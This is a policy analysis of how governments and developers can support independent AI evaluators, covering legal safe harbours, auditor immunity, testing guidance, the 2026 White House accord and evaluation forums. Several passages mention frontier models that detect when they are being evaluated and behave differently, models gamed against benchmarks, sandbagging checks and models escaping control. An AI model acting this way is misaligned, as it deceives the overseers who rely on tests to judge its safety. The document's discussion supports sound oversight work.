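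Two US laws could expose evaluators to lawsuits. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets a company sue people who access its computers without authorisation or beyond what it authorised. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act lets it sue people who circumvent technical protections on copyrighted work. It is unclear how either law applies to tricking a chatbot with a cleverly worded prompt. Some violations of these laws are also crimes. In some places, it is also a crime to deliberately generate certain kinds of image, even as a test.

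An evaluator may also be held liable if it tells a buyer or regulator that a model is safe and turns out to be wrong. ForHumanity, a charity that provides AI audit services, told NTIA that certified auditors should be liable for "false assurance of compliance". Financial auditors have long faced this problem. *Securitizing Audit Failure Risk* (2007) recounts that supporters of a cap on auditors' damages often argued that insurance against the largest claims was scarce or unavailable, and that audit firms therefore had to insure themselves. A small evaluator of frontier AI could hardly insure itself against such claims.

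Nobody knows how much testing these risks prevent. Longpre and colleagues relied on informal conversations among themselves and their colleagues, and they note that this sample excludes anyone the risks deterred altogether. The people they spoke to described researchers who chose milder tests than they wanted, or shared sensitive findings only with close contacts. If that is common, legal risk makes evaluations less thorough and less candid, and also discourages new evaluators. But researchers had also published many attacks on commercial models by then, and OpenAI's enforcement was often lax. At a workshop reported in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024), Harley Geiger of the Hacking Policy Council, who favoured more protection, said that real examples of deterred research would help the case for it.

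### Official guidance and safe harbours

The quickest way to protect evaluators is for prosecutors to announce whom they will not charge. In 2022 the US Justice Department said it would no longer seek charges under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act over good-faith security research. The policy does not stop companies from suing. It also concerns security flaws, whereas much AI testing looks for bias, toxic language or dangerous advice. Geiger wanted the law to cover these problems explicitly.

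Longpre and colleagues instead ask developers to make two voluntary commitments, a proposal from which most later work on the subject stems. In a legal safe harbour, a developer promises not to sue anyone who tests its released models in good faith and follows its rules for disclosing flaws. It treats the testing as authorised under the computer fraud law, makes no claim under the copyright law, and waives its terms of service for the testing. In a technical safe harbour, it makes all reasonable efforts not to penalise researchers' accounts, and offers appeals and reinstatement if it penalises them by mistake. In return, testers avoid private data, don't disrupt other users, report flaws promptly, and usually keep the details confidential for up to 90 days.

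Legal protection for testers depends mainly on who decides whether they acted in good faith. Meta and Anthropic already had safe harbours for conventional security research, but reserved that decision for themselves. A researcher with an embarrassing finding could not count on protection, so Longpre and colleagues want someone other than the company to make the final decision.

The main argument against a safe harbour is that criminals will claim to be researchers. The legal commitment protects only people who can show afterwards that they followed the rules, so a criminal would gain nothing from the claim. The technical commitment is harder to defend because a developer has to decide whether to suspend an account while the suspicious requests are still arriving, and a biologist testing a model's safeguards might well type the same thing as a would-be poisoner. Longpre and colleagues suggest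 that independent reviewers either approve researchers in advance or hear appeals after a suspension. For dangerous biology, advance approval seems the only sensible choice, even though it brings back some of the gatekeeping that the proposal was meant to remove.

Before the proposal was published, OpenAI read an early draft and extended its safe harbour to research on model vulnerabilities and academic work on model safety, though the exact scope remained unclear. Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024) then made the case for the proposal to the US government in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (February 2025) found that there was still no major developer offering comprehensive protection to outside evaluators.

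In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs programmes in which businesses reward people for finding flaws, launched a standard safe harbour for AI testing (HackerOne, 2026). Organisations that adopt it give good-faith researchers clear authorisation. HackerOne's chief legal officer told CyberScoop that the safe harbour builds on the Justice Department's policy and the company's earlier safe harbour for security research. With a standard text, researchers don't have to compare every developer's promises, but they are protected only at companies that adopt it.

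A legal safe harbour probably improves evaluation quality more than any other measure in this group. It lets several people test the same system and publish their findings without first winning the developer's goodwill. Under similar conditions, having more stock analysts reduced bias in forecasts, although that evidence comes from another field. A safe harbour is likely to do less to bring in new evaluators, since a researcher protected from lawsuits may still have no client, but this conclusion rests on reasoning alone. Government oversight improves only indirectly, because testers report flaws to the developer first. A government that wanted to learn about flaws sooner could ask for a copy of each serious report.

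### Immunity and state-assumed liability

US legislators have proposed stronger protection for a much smaller group, licensed evaluators. The June 2026 discussion draft, which calls them independent verification organisations (IVOs), would have made them immune from claims for losses caused by a model they had audited. Kalkar and colleagues note an exception for wilful misconduct. The draft's successor, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), was introduced in July and sets out the protection explicitly.

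Under this bill, nobody could sue an IVO over a catastrophe involving a model it had assessed while licensed, except for death or serious injury that the IVO caused by wilful misconduct. A catastrophe is an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in property damage, where the model helped someone use a weapon, committed a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped control. A victim suing under this exception would need clear and convincing evidence, and could not demand the IVO's documents until the IVO had had a chance to seek dismissal and the court had ruled on any such request. An IVO that followed its legal obligations and all applicable official guidance could not be guilty of wilful misconduct.

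If an IVO knowingly hid a fault and the model then destroyed $2 billion of property without hurting anyone, the immunity clause would prevent the owners from recovering anything from the IVO. But the clause covers only losses from a catastrophe that has happened, so as worded it would not seem to protect an IVO that wrongly warned that a model was dangerous and was sued by the developer over a lost launch. The bill thus protects evaluators better when they are too reassuring than when they are too alarming. Evaluators would already have reason to err on the reassuring side, since developers would choose and pay them.

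The bill keeps other penalties for careless work. An IVO may not knowingly misrepresent or omit anything material, and a senior person must sign each report. The government must revoke an IVO's licence if a model it verified fails to keep catastrophic risk acceptably low, unless the IVO had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer did not carry out. Losing its licence could force a specialist nonprofit to close, but would hurt a large consultancy much less, because most of a consultancy's income comes from elsewhere. A large consultancy also has the assets to pay damages, so the threat of a lawsuit would probably encourage more care there than at a nonprofit, but immunity removes that threat.

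Two proposals could keep some of that threat without scaring off small evaluators. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* proposes requiring developers to buy liability insurance, so that insurers would have their own money at stake when they judge the risk. *Securitizing Audit Failure Risk* proposes that audit firms issue bonds whose buyers would cover the largest failures.

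Under immunity, victims get nothing from the evaluator, whereas state-assumed liability, which Thurnherr and colleagues suggested as a temporary measure, has the government pay some or all of their damages. Suppose the biosecurity evaluator's $50,000 of expected legal costs came from a one in a thousand chance of a $50 million claim. The evaluator could bear the average cost, but one such claim would bankrupt it and leave most of the damage unpaid. If the government paid everything above $1 million, victims would receive the full sum, the evaluator's expected cost would fall to $1,000, and taxpayers would take on an expected cost of $49,000. The evaluator would still have $1 million at stake, enough to make a small organisation careful.

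Immunity would probably bring more firms into licensed auditing, particularly if insurers refused to cover them. It may also lower the quality of their work, though the effect would depend heavily on how readily the government revoked licences. Both judgements rest on reasoning alone. Neither the immunity nor the licence helps an academic who tests a public model from an ordinary account. For oversight, the bill's most useful provision here may be a yearly report to Congress on how many IVOs hold licences, whether they can meet demand and what keeps others out. This would give the government regular figures on entry, which nobody collects yet.

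## Clear expectations: guidance, standards and voluntary commitments

Free software and legal protection do little for an evaluator if nobody wants its work. A government can try to create demand by saying which risks it expects evaluators to test for and how they should document the results. This measure covers any such non-binding statement by a government or a recognised body, as well as voluntary commitments, in which developers publicly promise to do what a government expects.

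Guidance, technical standards and legal duties can all cover the same practice, such as reporting a confidence interval, which shows how much a score might change if the evaluator repeated the test with similar questions. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, by officials at Canada's industry department (ISED), proposes that almost all evaluations include one. This is guidance, which evaluators may follow, adapt or ignore. A technical standard would turn the advice into a requirement precise enough to check, such as a 95% interval beside every headline score, calculated by a stated formula. Evaluators can usually choose whether to use a standard, unless a contract or law obliges them to. Under a legal duty, whoever left the interval out would face a penalty.

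### How an expectation could create demand

Thurnherr and colleagues suggested that governments signal which evaluations they expect. For example, a government could announce that every frontier developer should commission a yearly test of whether its model helps people make biological weapons. If developers and investors believed the announcement, perhaps because they thought a law might follow, developers would set aside money for the test and investors would back organisations that can run it. Officials and customers could compare models because every developer would be testing for the same thing. A new evaluator would also know what to build without guessing what developers will want next year.

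All of this depends on people believing the government. Suppose the hypothetical biosecurity evaluator has a 15% chance of finding work today, would have a 25% chance if developers did what the government expects, and needs a 17.5% chance to break even. It should enter if it thinks developers are at least 25% likely to comply, since 15% plus a quarter of the extra ten points is 17.5%. If a new government then drops the expectation, the evaluator loses its money, and fewer people will believe the next announcement.

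No one has measured whether such announcements bring in AI evaluators. The argument that they do is plausible for a government that has kept its word before, but much weaker for one that changes its AI policy every year or two.

### Advice on running a test

The main official documents of 2026 deal more with how to run and report tests than with which tests governments want. *NIST AI 800-2*, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published as a draft for public comment, covers how to set an evaluation's goals, choose benchmarks that suit them, design the procedure and draw out a model's best performance.

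In July 2026 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science built on NIST's draft to produce *Best Practice*, which is meant to help new third-party evaluators. The network has ten members, including the United States, the European Union, Kenya and Singapore. *Best Practice* covers automated evaluations, in which software marks the model's answers, often with the help of another language model. The network chose these because new evaluators will probably run them first.

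The biosecurity evaluator could apply this advice to its 200 questions about failed laboratory experiments. It would first write down why it is running the test and exactly what the test measures, such as "finding the mistake in a written account of an experiment" rather than "biological danger", which is too vague. It would check whether the strongest models all score too highly for the test to separate them, and whether developers might have trained on the questions. Biologists would mark a sample of the answers by hand to check the automated marking.

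The evaluator should score every model by the same rules, but it may word the prompts differently for each one. Different wording helps when measuring the most a model can do, because a prompt that works badly with that model will hide some of its ability. The evaluator should record each change of wording, the reason for it and its effect, so that others can judge whether the test was fair.

A beginner who did all this would probably run a much better test. But the International Network left out how to build a test, how to interpret the results, red-teaming, human uplift studies and tests of how a model tends to behave. For tests of AI agents, it mostly refers evaluators to other documents, including NIST's and one from METR. The omitted topics cover most of what worries governments about frontier models. For example, METR didn't have enough hard tasks for Claude Mythos 5, which was a problem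 of building tests.

The network also leaves open whether a cheaper version of a test, using less computing, counts as good practice. If it does not, guidance that the network wrote to help newcomers could raise costs for the small evaluators among them.

### Advice on reporting the results

ISED Canada proposes that evaluators state at least the purpose of the test, the method, the exact model and its settings, the limits of the results and any conflicts of interest. To show why reports should also state uncertainty, its officials give the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly. The 95% confidence interval for that score runs from 74% to 89%, so a rival that scores 87 may be no better. An evaluator that treats the two scores as independent would need about 600 questions per model before a four-point gap was unlikely to be due to chance. A small evaluator may lack the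 resources to run that many questions, but it can still report how uncertain its ranking is.

The same officials want evaluators to withhold dangerous questions and answers, working methods for defeating a model's safeguards, and a large share of any test that developers might train on. Evaluators could give the public a general description and share sensitive details with the developer or a trusted government body. This would help government oversight, because officials could examine dangerous results that should not be public. But an evaluator can follow the guidance without sending the government anything.

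In *Audit Cards* (2025), Staufer, Yang and colleagues propose a short summary called an audit card, which describes the circumstances of an evaluation as well as the test. It would state who the auditors are, what they covered, how they tested, what resources and access they had, how they protected the integrity of the process, and how others could review it. The researchers found that most existing evaluation reports omitted important context, such as conflicts of interest and the level of access to the model.

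That context can change how much weight a result deserves. Suppose two teams each report no sign of sandbagging, but one spent two days with an ordinary customer's account and the other spent six weeks inside the company with access to its records. The second team had a far better chance of finding a problem. Audit cards would let a reader see this without working it out from two long reports.

AEF-1, a standard associated with the AI Evaluator Forum, a group for third-party evaluators, sets minimum conditions of access, independence and transparency for their work. When a developer offers a new evaluator a poor contract, the evaluator can point to the standard, which is easier than arguing for each condition from scratch. But the developer can still hire another evaluator that will accept less. AEF-1 should therefore help new evaluators more if developers adopt it too, or if a government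 announces that it will give less weight to evaluations that fall short of it.

Good reporting standards very probably improve evaluation quality, mostly by making evaluators more candid about what they did and did not do. Documented cases show reports omitting important context. The claim that guidance will fix this is based only on reasoning, since nobody has compared reports from evaluators who follow it with reports from those who don't.

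### Narrower experiments and gamed tests

Thurnherr and colleagues acknowledge a drawback to their own suggestion, which is that people may experiment less with other evaluations if a government signals too confidently which ones it wants. For example, if the government asks for a written biology test, an evaluator that would rather observe people working in a laboratory has to persuade funders to pay for a study no official has requested. The laboratory study might be the better test, and in a field this young the government could easily choose the wrong one. ISED Canada has a similar concern that overly rigid reporting rules could limit innovation or encourage people to game them.

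Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco, in *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, take the point about gaming much further. They start from the economist Charles Goodhart's 1975 observation that once people know how they will be measured, they aim for the measure and lose sight of its purpose. Volkswagen's engineers, for example, wrote software that recognised an emissions test and changed how the car ran until the test was over.

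AI developers could do something similar on purpose, but Gasser and colleagues also worry about models that adapt without being instructed to. They cite evidence that frontier models can detect when they are being evaluated and can sometimes identify the purpose. Developers can also train on a test by accident. OpenAI disclosed that GPT-4's training data included several standard benchmarks. A higher score may then reflect either real ability or familiarity with the questions.

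A government that creates demand for a test may shorten the test's useful life. The risk is greatest when it names a particular test and a score to aim for. Developers who take the expectation seriously will work to raise that score, so the scores become less informative just as officials begin to rely on them.

Models do not ordinarily learn permanently from an outsider's test, so Gasser and colleagues overstate the problem when they write that models absorb the lessons of an evaluation while it is still going on, with no human involved. A model may behave differently because its input looks like a test, which is a serious problem, but it will not retain the answers for the next test unless they enter its later training. Evaluators can make that much less likely by keeping their questions private.

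Their remedies are still sensible. They want independent reviews of whether each test still tracks the risk it was designed for, several evaluators with different incentives, and sunset clauses, under which a benchmark lapses unless someone shows that it still works. They also want overseers to focus more on process, such as who takes part and what counts as evidence of harm, than on target numbers. The NIST and network documents do fairly well by this reasoning because they cover evaluators' practices, such as record-keeping, which a developer cannot train a model to score highly on.

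A March 2026 NIST report found that monitoring of AI systems after release was still underdeveloped compared with testing before release. This makes it harder to notice when a model's test scores have stopped predicting how it behaves in ordinary use.

A government could avoid much of the difficulty by naming the risk and the facts it wants reported, while leaving evaluators to choose the test. Results would be somewhat harder to compare, since scores from two different biology tests mean little side by side. As a reasonable compromise, every evaluator could run the same small, private test alongside one of its own, and the government could replace the shared test regularly. Documented cases of leaked benchmarks support the advice to name risks instead of tests, but the compromise is based only on reasoning.

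### The White House accord

In September 2026 the US government obtained a public commitment to outside evaluation from six companies at once. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September with leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. "Super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI in general. The accord is about a page long.

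According to the Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026), each company promised to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess whether its controls, monitoring and detection work as intended. This was one of four layers of control, none of which had a date.

On 3 December, officials and the companies agreed on dates, and SpaceX is now listed in place of xAI. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* and Stan's (2026) *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* both give the dates.

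| What each company promised in September | What it agreed in December |
|---|---|
| Controls that monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and use, and prevent unintended hacking | Announce a roadmap by 31 December 2026; have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 |
| An internal team to check that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems | Form the team by 31 December 2026 |
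| An independent outside auditor or evaluator to assess the controls | Hire an auditor by 31 December 2026 |
| An independent board committee to receive reports and oversee fixes | Aim to hold a meeting by 31 January 2027 |

The companies face no stated penalty for missing these dates. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, reports that the White House announced no way of enforcing the accord, which Trump called "morally binding". The signatories accepted that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. That is the closest thing to a threat, but a weak one, because Trump still opposes federal legislation.

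The signatories and their supporters also disagree about whether more will follow. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg both called the accord "a start". Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, treated the job as done. An evaluator deciding whether to hire staff would learn very little from this about what developers will want in two years.

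Investors might supply some of the missing pressure. Basu reports that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when it signed, and that OpenAI had put off its own listing until it could make safety decisions with confidence. Shareholders who have heard about an independent audit may reasonably ask to see the result, but a favourable report from a well-known firm may satisfy them even if its scope is narrow.

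### What the accord has produced so far

By 6 December the accord had produced a timetable, which took about nine weeks to agree. The first deadline had not yet passed, so it was too early to say whether the companies would keep their promises. Stan notes that the companies have no date by which their auditors must finish. A company could therefore meet the deadline by signing a contract on 31 December, even if no testing had been done.

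Even full compliance would be hard to attribute to the accord. By then Anthropic was already paying Accenture to evaluate it and had given a METR team deep access, and OpenAI had admitted several evaluators in November. OpenAI did so after the accord, but not necessarily because of it. New auditors at Meta or SpaceX would be better evidence of the accord's effect, since Brundage and colleagues had found Meta and xAI less consistent about outside testing.

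The wording also affects who can do the work. In September the companies could "partner with" an auditor or evaluator, but in December they promised to "hire an external auditor". METR accepts no money from AI companies, so on a literal reading they could partner with it but not hire it. The White House may not have meant anything by the change, but a company that preferred to pay an audit firm could cite the newer wording.

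The accord will probably bring in few new evaluators, at least at first. An organisation without staff or a relationship with a developer could hardly acquire both in the 28 days between the December meeting and the deadline. Checking whether a company's controls work is also close to what audit and consulting firms already do in information security, and quite far from what a few biologists and engineers could offer. These firms are already entering the field. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, describes a new joint service from the US accountants' body AICPA and the certifier AIUC, which combines an established type of audit with quarterly technical tests of AI agents. The prediction about new evaluators rests on reasoning alone, and would change if the companies promised to use evaluators they had not worked with before.

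The likely effect on quality is mixed. An auditor can confirm that a control works as intended even when the control was designed to do too little. One company's staff might review every suspicious session within an hour, while another's review one in a hundred each week. Both companies can pass if they do what they planned. Each company sets its own minimum standards, which it has to finish a month after it is due to hire its auditors. An auditor hired early could perhaps influence those standards, but it would then be checking controls it had helped to design.

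Desai identifies this kind of conflict as a gap in the accord, which doesn't define who counts as a qualified auditor or what independence requires. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different rigour. Desai runs a firm that sells accredited AI audits and would benefit from stricter requirements, but the gap is clear from the wording of the promise. Any outside check is probably an improvement at a company that had none, but the accord gives little reason to expect better evaluations at companies that already had them. This too is an inference, since there are no results to examine.

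The companies may fill the gap themselves. They agreed in the accord to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices. According to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, these three developers also plan to launch a standards body by early 2027, without government oversight. They know more than anyone about how their models work, and could probably agree on common rules faster than a government. But they would be writing the standards outsiders judge them by, and would have an interest in tests they can pass. A government that relied on such a body would need enough expertise of its own to notice if the standards were too low.

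Government oversight gains the least. Under the accord, auditors report to a committee of the company's board, and the companies did not promise to send the reports to officials. The government can see whether a company has announced an auditor, but it may not learn what the auditor found. This judgement is based on a single documented case, the accord, whose text is clear but which has barely been put into practice.

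The administration has other ways to ask. Its AI task force adopted a charter at its first meeting on 15 October and commissioned a report on AI risks from the president's science advisers, according to Semafor's *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (2026). It also told developers to report incidents and warned them that it would not tolerate "a failure to take responsibility" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). The task force has 120 days to work out how the government should handle AI. If that period is counted from the first meeting, it ends in mid-February 2027, about two weeks after the last of the companies' deadlines. The task force could use those two weeks to ask each company for its auditor's name, terms and any findings.

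## Forums where evaluators, developers and governments meet

A dialogue forum is a standing group where organisations share information about AI evaluation or agree on how to do it. The group has no power to make anyone comply. The companies in the White House accord agreed to meet regularly to set standards. Governments can also arrange such meetings and include evaluators whom the developers might not have invited.

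The main argument for a forum is that it saves a lot of separate negotiation. Gruetzemacher, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *An International Consortium for Evaluations of Societal-Scale Risks from Advanced AI*, proposed a central body with both developers and evaluators as members. Ten evaluators, six developers and five governments would have 140 relationships to maintain if each dealt separately with every member of the other two groups. With a central body, they would need only 21, one each. Gruetzemacher and colleagues also hoped to steer evaluators towards neglected risks, since evaluators in 2023 seemed to concentrate on the most extreme ones. These arguments rest on reasoning alone. If one body arranges most of the relationships, an evaluator that it leaves out also has few other ways to reach developers and governments.

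### The evaluators' association

According to Transluce's *Governance* page, the nonprofit founded and chairs the AI Evaluator Forum. The forum's main products are the AEF-1 standard and a September 2026 open letter. Because developers and governments are not members, evaluators can agree there on what to ask of developers before negotiating with them.

Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, counts twelve member organisations and doubts that they are as independent as they claim. He traces money from billionaires who invest in AI companies, through charities they fund, to many of the evaluators. People also move between these groups. For example, a METR board member was also a founding adviser to Transluce, and the head of another organisation, Guidelight, used to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics. He asks how people would react to the same arrangement in the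 oil or tobacco industry.

Some shared history is inevitable in a field of a few hundred people, and none of this shows that anyone changed a finding. But the ties still matter for new evaluators trying to enter the field. The forum describes its members as "leading research organizations". If those members mostly share funders and former colleagues, they may find it hard to recognise good work by people they have never heard of.

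### The developers' association

The Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* page lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. A member has to prove that it can develop or deploy frontier models at scale, which excludes evaluators regardless of the quality of their work. It must also have a safety review that could delay a launch, support outside research, including third-party evaluations, and help fund the forum for at least three years.

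The forum still pays for evaluators' work. The Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) describes a $12 million AI Safety Fund, with money from four developers and several philanthropists. The fund gave $4 million to 12 recipients in its first round and more than $5.2 million to 11 in its second. One grant went to SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 questions about solving practical problems in virus research. The Meridian Institute, a separate body, managed the fund until 2025, when the institute announced that it was closing. The forum then took over and awarded the second round itself, so researchers who want this money now apply to an association of the companies they may test.

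In March 2025 the six companies also agreed to share information about flaws in their models, threats against them and dangerous capabilities. Governments do not take part in this exchange, but the Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* page shows that the forum comments on official proposals and testifies to Congress.

In August 2025 the Frontier Model Forum reported that few outside organisations could carry out rigorous and secure assessments. It described three reasons to hire an outside evaluator: to check the developer's own tests, to test the model by different methods, or to supply expertise that the developer lacks. The third probably gives new evaluators their best chance of being hired, because a developer with too few virologists, for example, has a reason to try an unknown team. It is also the least independent of the three roles, since the evaluator works more or less as extra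 staff.

### The groups that governments convene

The largest government forum is the AI Consortium, which NIST announced in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute Consortium, with more than 280 organisations. NIST renamed it and broadened its purpose in May 2026. Its members include state and local governments, nonprofits, Microsoft, Google and OpenAI, as MeriTalk reports.

According to NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs*, any organisation, including a foreign one, may apply to join if it can contribute expertise, products, data or models. Individuals cannot join. NIST screens applicants, and those it accepts sign a research agreement that names everyone who will take part. Six task groups are to produce, among other things, early drafts of testing standards and templates for documenting models and tests. One group covers chemical and biological security, which would suit the hypothetical biosecurity evaluator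 well.

Membership would do little for the evaluator's reputation, though. A member can describe its role publicly only with a fixed text stating that NIST does not endorse any product or service used. That is reasonable, because NIST does not test how well applicants evaluate models. But a small evaluator may want to join mainly to tell developers that it is a member.

Only governments are members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Researchers and companies attend some of its meetings, including one in San Diego in 2025. The UK AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* records what the members agreed there, including that evaluators should consider how models perform in different languages and cultures and should put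 their main findings in terms that non-specialists can follow. The participants did not settle how much evaluators should publish or how flexible a report template should be. The UK AI Security Institute says the network's *Best Practice* guidance is meant for evaluators.

### The gatekeeping dilemma

A closed forum keeps out newcomers, while an open one makes it hard to discuss anything sensitive. Six companies that have signed an agreement might tell one another how someone defeated a model's safeguards, but sending the same details to 280 organisations would be unwise.

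Suppose a closed forum refuses to admit the hypothetical biosecurity evaluator because it has no track record, although nobody has looked at its work. Developers then hire mainly from the forum's members, and the evaluator's chance of work falls from 20% to 16%. Its expected income drops to $320,000, which no longer covers its expected costs of $350,000, so it stays out of the market and still has no track record the next year.

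An open forum would admit a new evaluator but might not help it much. If membership costs $20,000 in staff time a year, it has to raise the evaluator's chance of winning $2 million of work by at least one percentage point to be worth it. Membership in a very large group with strict limits on publicity is far from certain to do that.

In 2026, the European Commission invited applications for a workshop on the qualifications that outside evaluators of general-purpose models with systemic risks should have. It selected people for their experience of high-quality evaluations, their influential writing on the subject, or both. Members of the Commission's Network of Evaluators who focused on the topic only had to mention their membership. They had joined the network by attending an earlier workshop and agreeing to be listed, so attending one workshop made it easier to get into the next.

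The biosecurity evaluator would probably have missed a discussion about what evaluators like it should have to prove. The Commission did leave one useful way in, because a team can write a good white paper without access to an unreleased model. But the call gave "prominent" white papers as its example, and newcomers' papers are seldom prominent.

Established evaluators tend to belong to several groups at once. METR lists its membership of the US consortium and a Californian cybersecurity task force, a partnership with the UK institute, and technical help for the European AI Office. METR's experience is a good reason to invite it, but a government that relies on the same few organisations will mostly hear about the difficulties that established evaluators face.

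One compromise is an open forum with some closed groups. NIST may set up separate groups for national security research, and PolicyRisk's *NIST Rebrands AI Safety Group and Opens Doors Wider* explains that NIST alone would decide who joins them. This protects secrets, but the most useful contacts may also be in the closed groups.

Forums would do better to choose members by testing them. A forum could give every applicant the same model with a planted flaw, then admit those who find the flaw and report it clearly. The biosecurity evaluator could pass without having worked for a developer. Someone would have to build and replace these tests, and a team good at finding planted flaws might be worse at finding unexpected ones. Testing would still be fairer than requiring a track record that only members can easily get.

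An open forum probably helps new evaluators enter the field slightly, but a closed one may make entry harder if developers treat membership as a sign of quality. The membership rules are well documented, but their effect on entry is only inferred. None of the works discussed here compares evaluation with and without a forum.

### Who designed and who ran the joint tests

An organisation that joins a forum may still have little control over the work. Adan and colleagues provide the best evidence of this. They distinguish control over an evaluation's design from control over its resources (computers, data, funding and access to models). They also ask how independent the evaluators were, including whether the evaluators could repeat the test and publish their findings.

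The researchers began with more than 200 sources on AI evaluation in Africa between November 2022 and December 2025, and found twelve projects that met their criteria. Three of the researchers assessed each project separately, then settled their disagreements by discussion.

| Who designed the evaluation | Who controlled the resources | Projects | Independence of the African participants |
|---|---|---|---|
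| Outsiders | Outsiders | 3 | None in one; not assessed in two |
| Partly an African team | Outsiders | 1 | Minimal |
| An African team | Outsiders | 3 | Partial |
| An African team | Partly an African team | 1 | Partial |
| An African team | An African team | 2 | High |
| An African team | Nobody ran a model | 2 | Assessed only for written analysis |

The two highly independent projects were not especially expensive. Sunbird AI in Uganda tested speech recognition with about 20 hours of processor time, which a foundation grant paid for. Researchers at South African universities used volunteers, their own computers and some paid cloud services. By contrast, African hospitals only collected the scans for a fetal ultrasound study that researchers in Barcelona designed and ran. That study needed only one consumer-grade graphics card, so a lack of hardware does not explain the hospitals' small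 role.

Adan and colleagues acknowledge that the pattern is partly true by definition, because someone who cannot run or repeat a test does not count as independent. To see whether it was peculiar to Africa, they also looked at three joint tests by the international network, whose members are mostly rich countries.

In the November 2024 pilot, the United States, the United Kingdom and Singapore tested Meta's Llama 3.1. In February 2025 the network tested models in ten languages and on cybersecurity. The third exercise, in July 2025, tested AI agents, including whether they leaked sensitive information or helped with fraud and cyberattacks. The United States did not take part in the third exercise, which leaves 29 records, each covering one institute in one exercise. Seven of these do not show what the institute did, because the pilot's report names only the three lead institutes. In 13 of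 the other 22, the institute ran models, and in eight of those 13 it was also a lead.

| Institute | Role in February 2025 | Role in July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Led and ran models | Led and ran models |
| United Kingdom | Led and ran models | Led and ran models |
| Japan | Led and ran models | Language work |
| Australia | Designed new parts and ran models | Designed new parts and ran models |
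| France | Designed new parts | Designed new parts and ran models |
| South Korea | Language work | Designed new parts and ran models |
| EU AI Office | Discussion and analysis | Ran models |
| United States | Helped with analysis | Did not take part |
| Canada | Language work | Language work |
| Kenya | Language work | Designed new parts and did language work |

Kenya's role grew between the second and third exercises. In February its staff marked the models' answers in Kiswahili and wrote the analysis for that language. In July they also built ten new tasks on fraud and phishing. France's was the only other non-leading institute to contribute new tasks. But Singapore ran Kenya's tasks, using its own platform and scoring rules. Australia, France and South Korea also helped design the July exercise without leading it, and all three ran models.

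Canada's record makes it hard to explain this by national income. Its institute translated prompts into Cantonese and Farsi, marked the answers and analysed the results, but no document shows it running a model in any exercise. Japan helped to lead the February exercise and ran its own tests, but did only language work in July.

Canada and Kenya may have preferred the language work, but Adan and colleagues could not tell from the documents. They also warn that the reports may describe the leaders' work more fully, so some roles may have gone unrecorded. Two of the three joint tests also appear among the African projects, so the second half of the study does not independently confirm the first.

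The need for a developer's permission seems an unlikely explanation for the February language tests. Singapore tested Mistral Large and Gemma 2, which anyone can download, so Kenya did not need permission to run them, although it may have lacked the computers or the staff.

The researchers suggest that every participant should lead at least one part of a joint test, including the scoring, and should get direct access to the models. Participants should also be free to publish separately and to keep using the tests they helped to build. This would make the exercises slower and perhaps less consistent, but institutes would learn more from them. So far, these exercises have increased participation more than they have helped new evaluators enter the field.

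### What evaluators agreed in September 2026

In September 2026 several heads of frontier companies promised outside evaluators access much like an employee's, as Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) recounts. Within days the evaluators' association had an answer. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter of 18 September, had more than 100 signatories at first and later over 200. They included the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton and staff of METR, SecureBio and Transluce. They asked for at least these conditions:

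- Evaluators keep full editorial control and disclose and reduce conflicts of interest. No frontier company owns or governs them or does other significant business with them, and no payment depends on what they find.
- Developers bring in several evaluators with different expertise, and let them explain where they disagree with one another or with the company's staff.
- Evaluators are open about their methods, findings and terms of access, and can speak freely to the company's board. The company may redact only to protect things like intellectual property, privacy and security, through a process with a time limit.
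- Developers do not retaliate over unflattering findings, and evaluators have funding they can count on even then.
- Evaluators get the same access as highly privileged employees, except to customers' and other third parties' sensitive data. This includes private conversations with staff.

These conditions are fairly demanding, and evaluators would have struggled to get them by bargaining individually. They are also vague where the evaluators probably disagree. For example, both METR, which refuses developers' money, and an evaluator that charges a fixed fee can meet the condition on payment. The signatories also did not say who should decide whether a redaction is justified, so a company could still cite intellectual property to remove the most important evidence.

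The letter would have mixed effects on new evaluators. Developers that followed it would need more evaluators, but each would need "deep relevant technical expertise", and the signatories did not say how an unknown team could demonstrate it. The letter's protections against retaliation would help small evaluators most, since they are least able to survive a lawsuit or a lost contract.

Everyone signed the letter in a personal capacity, so no organisation made a commitment. Two months later Transluce, whose chief executive had signed, made an agreement with OpenAI that included limits on access and publication inconsistent with the letter. That may well have been better than no access, but it shows that a forum can do little when even its chair has a good reason to accept less than the forum asks for.

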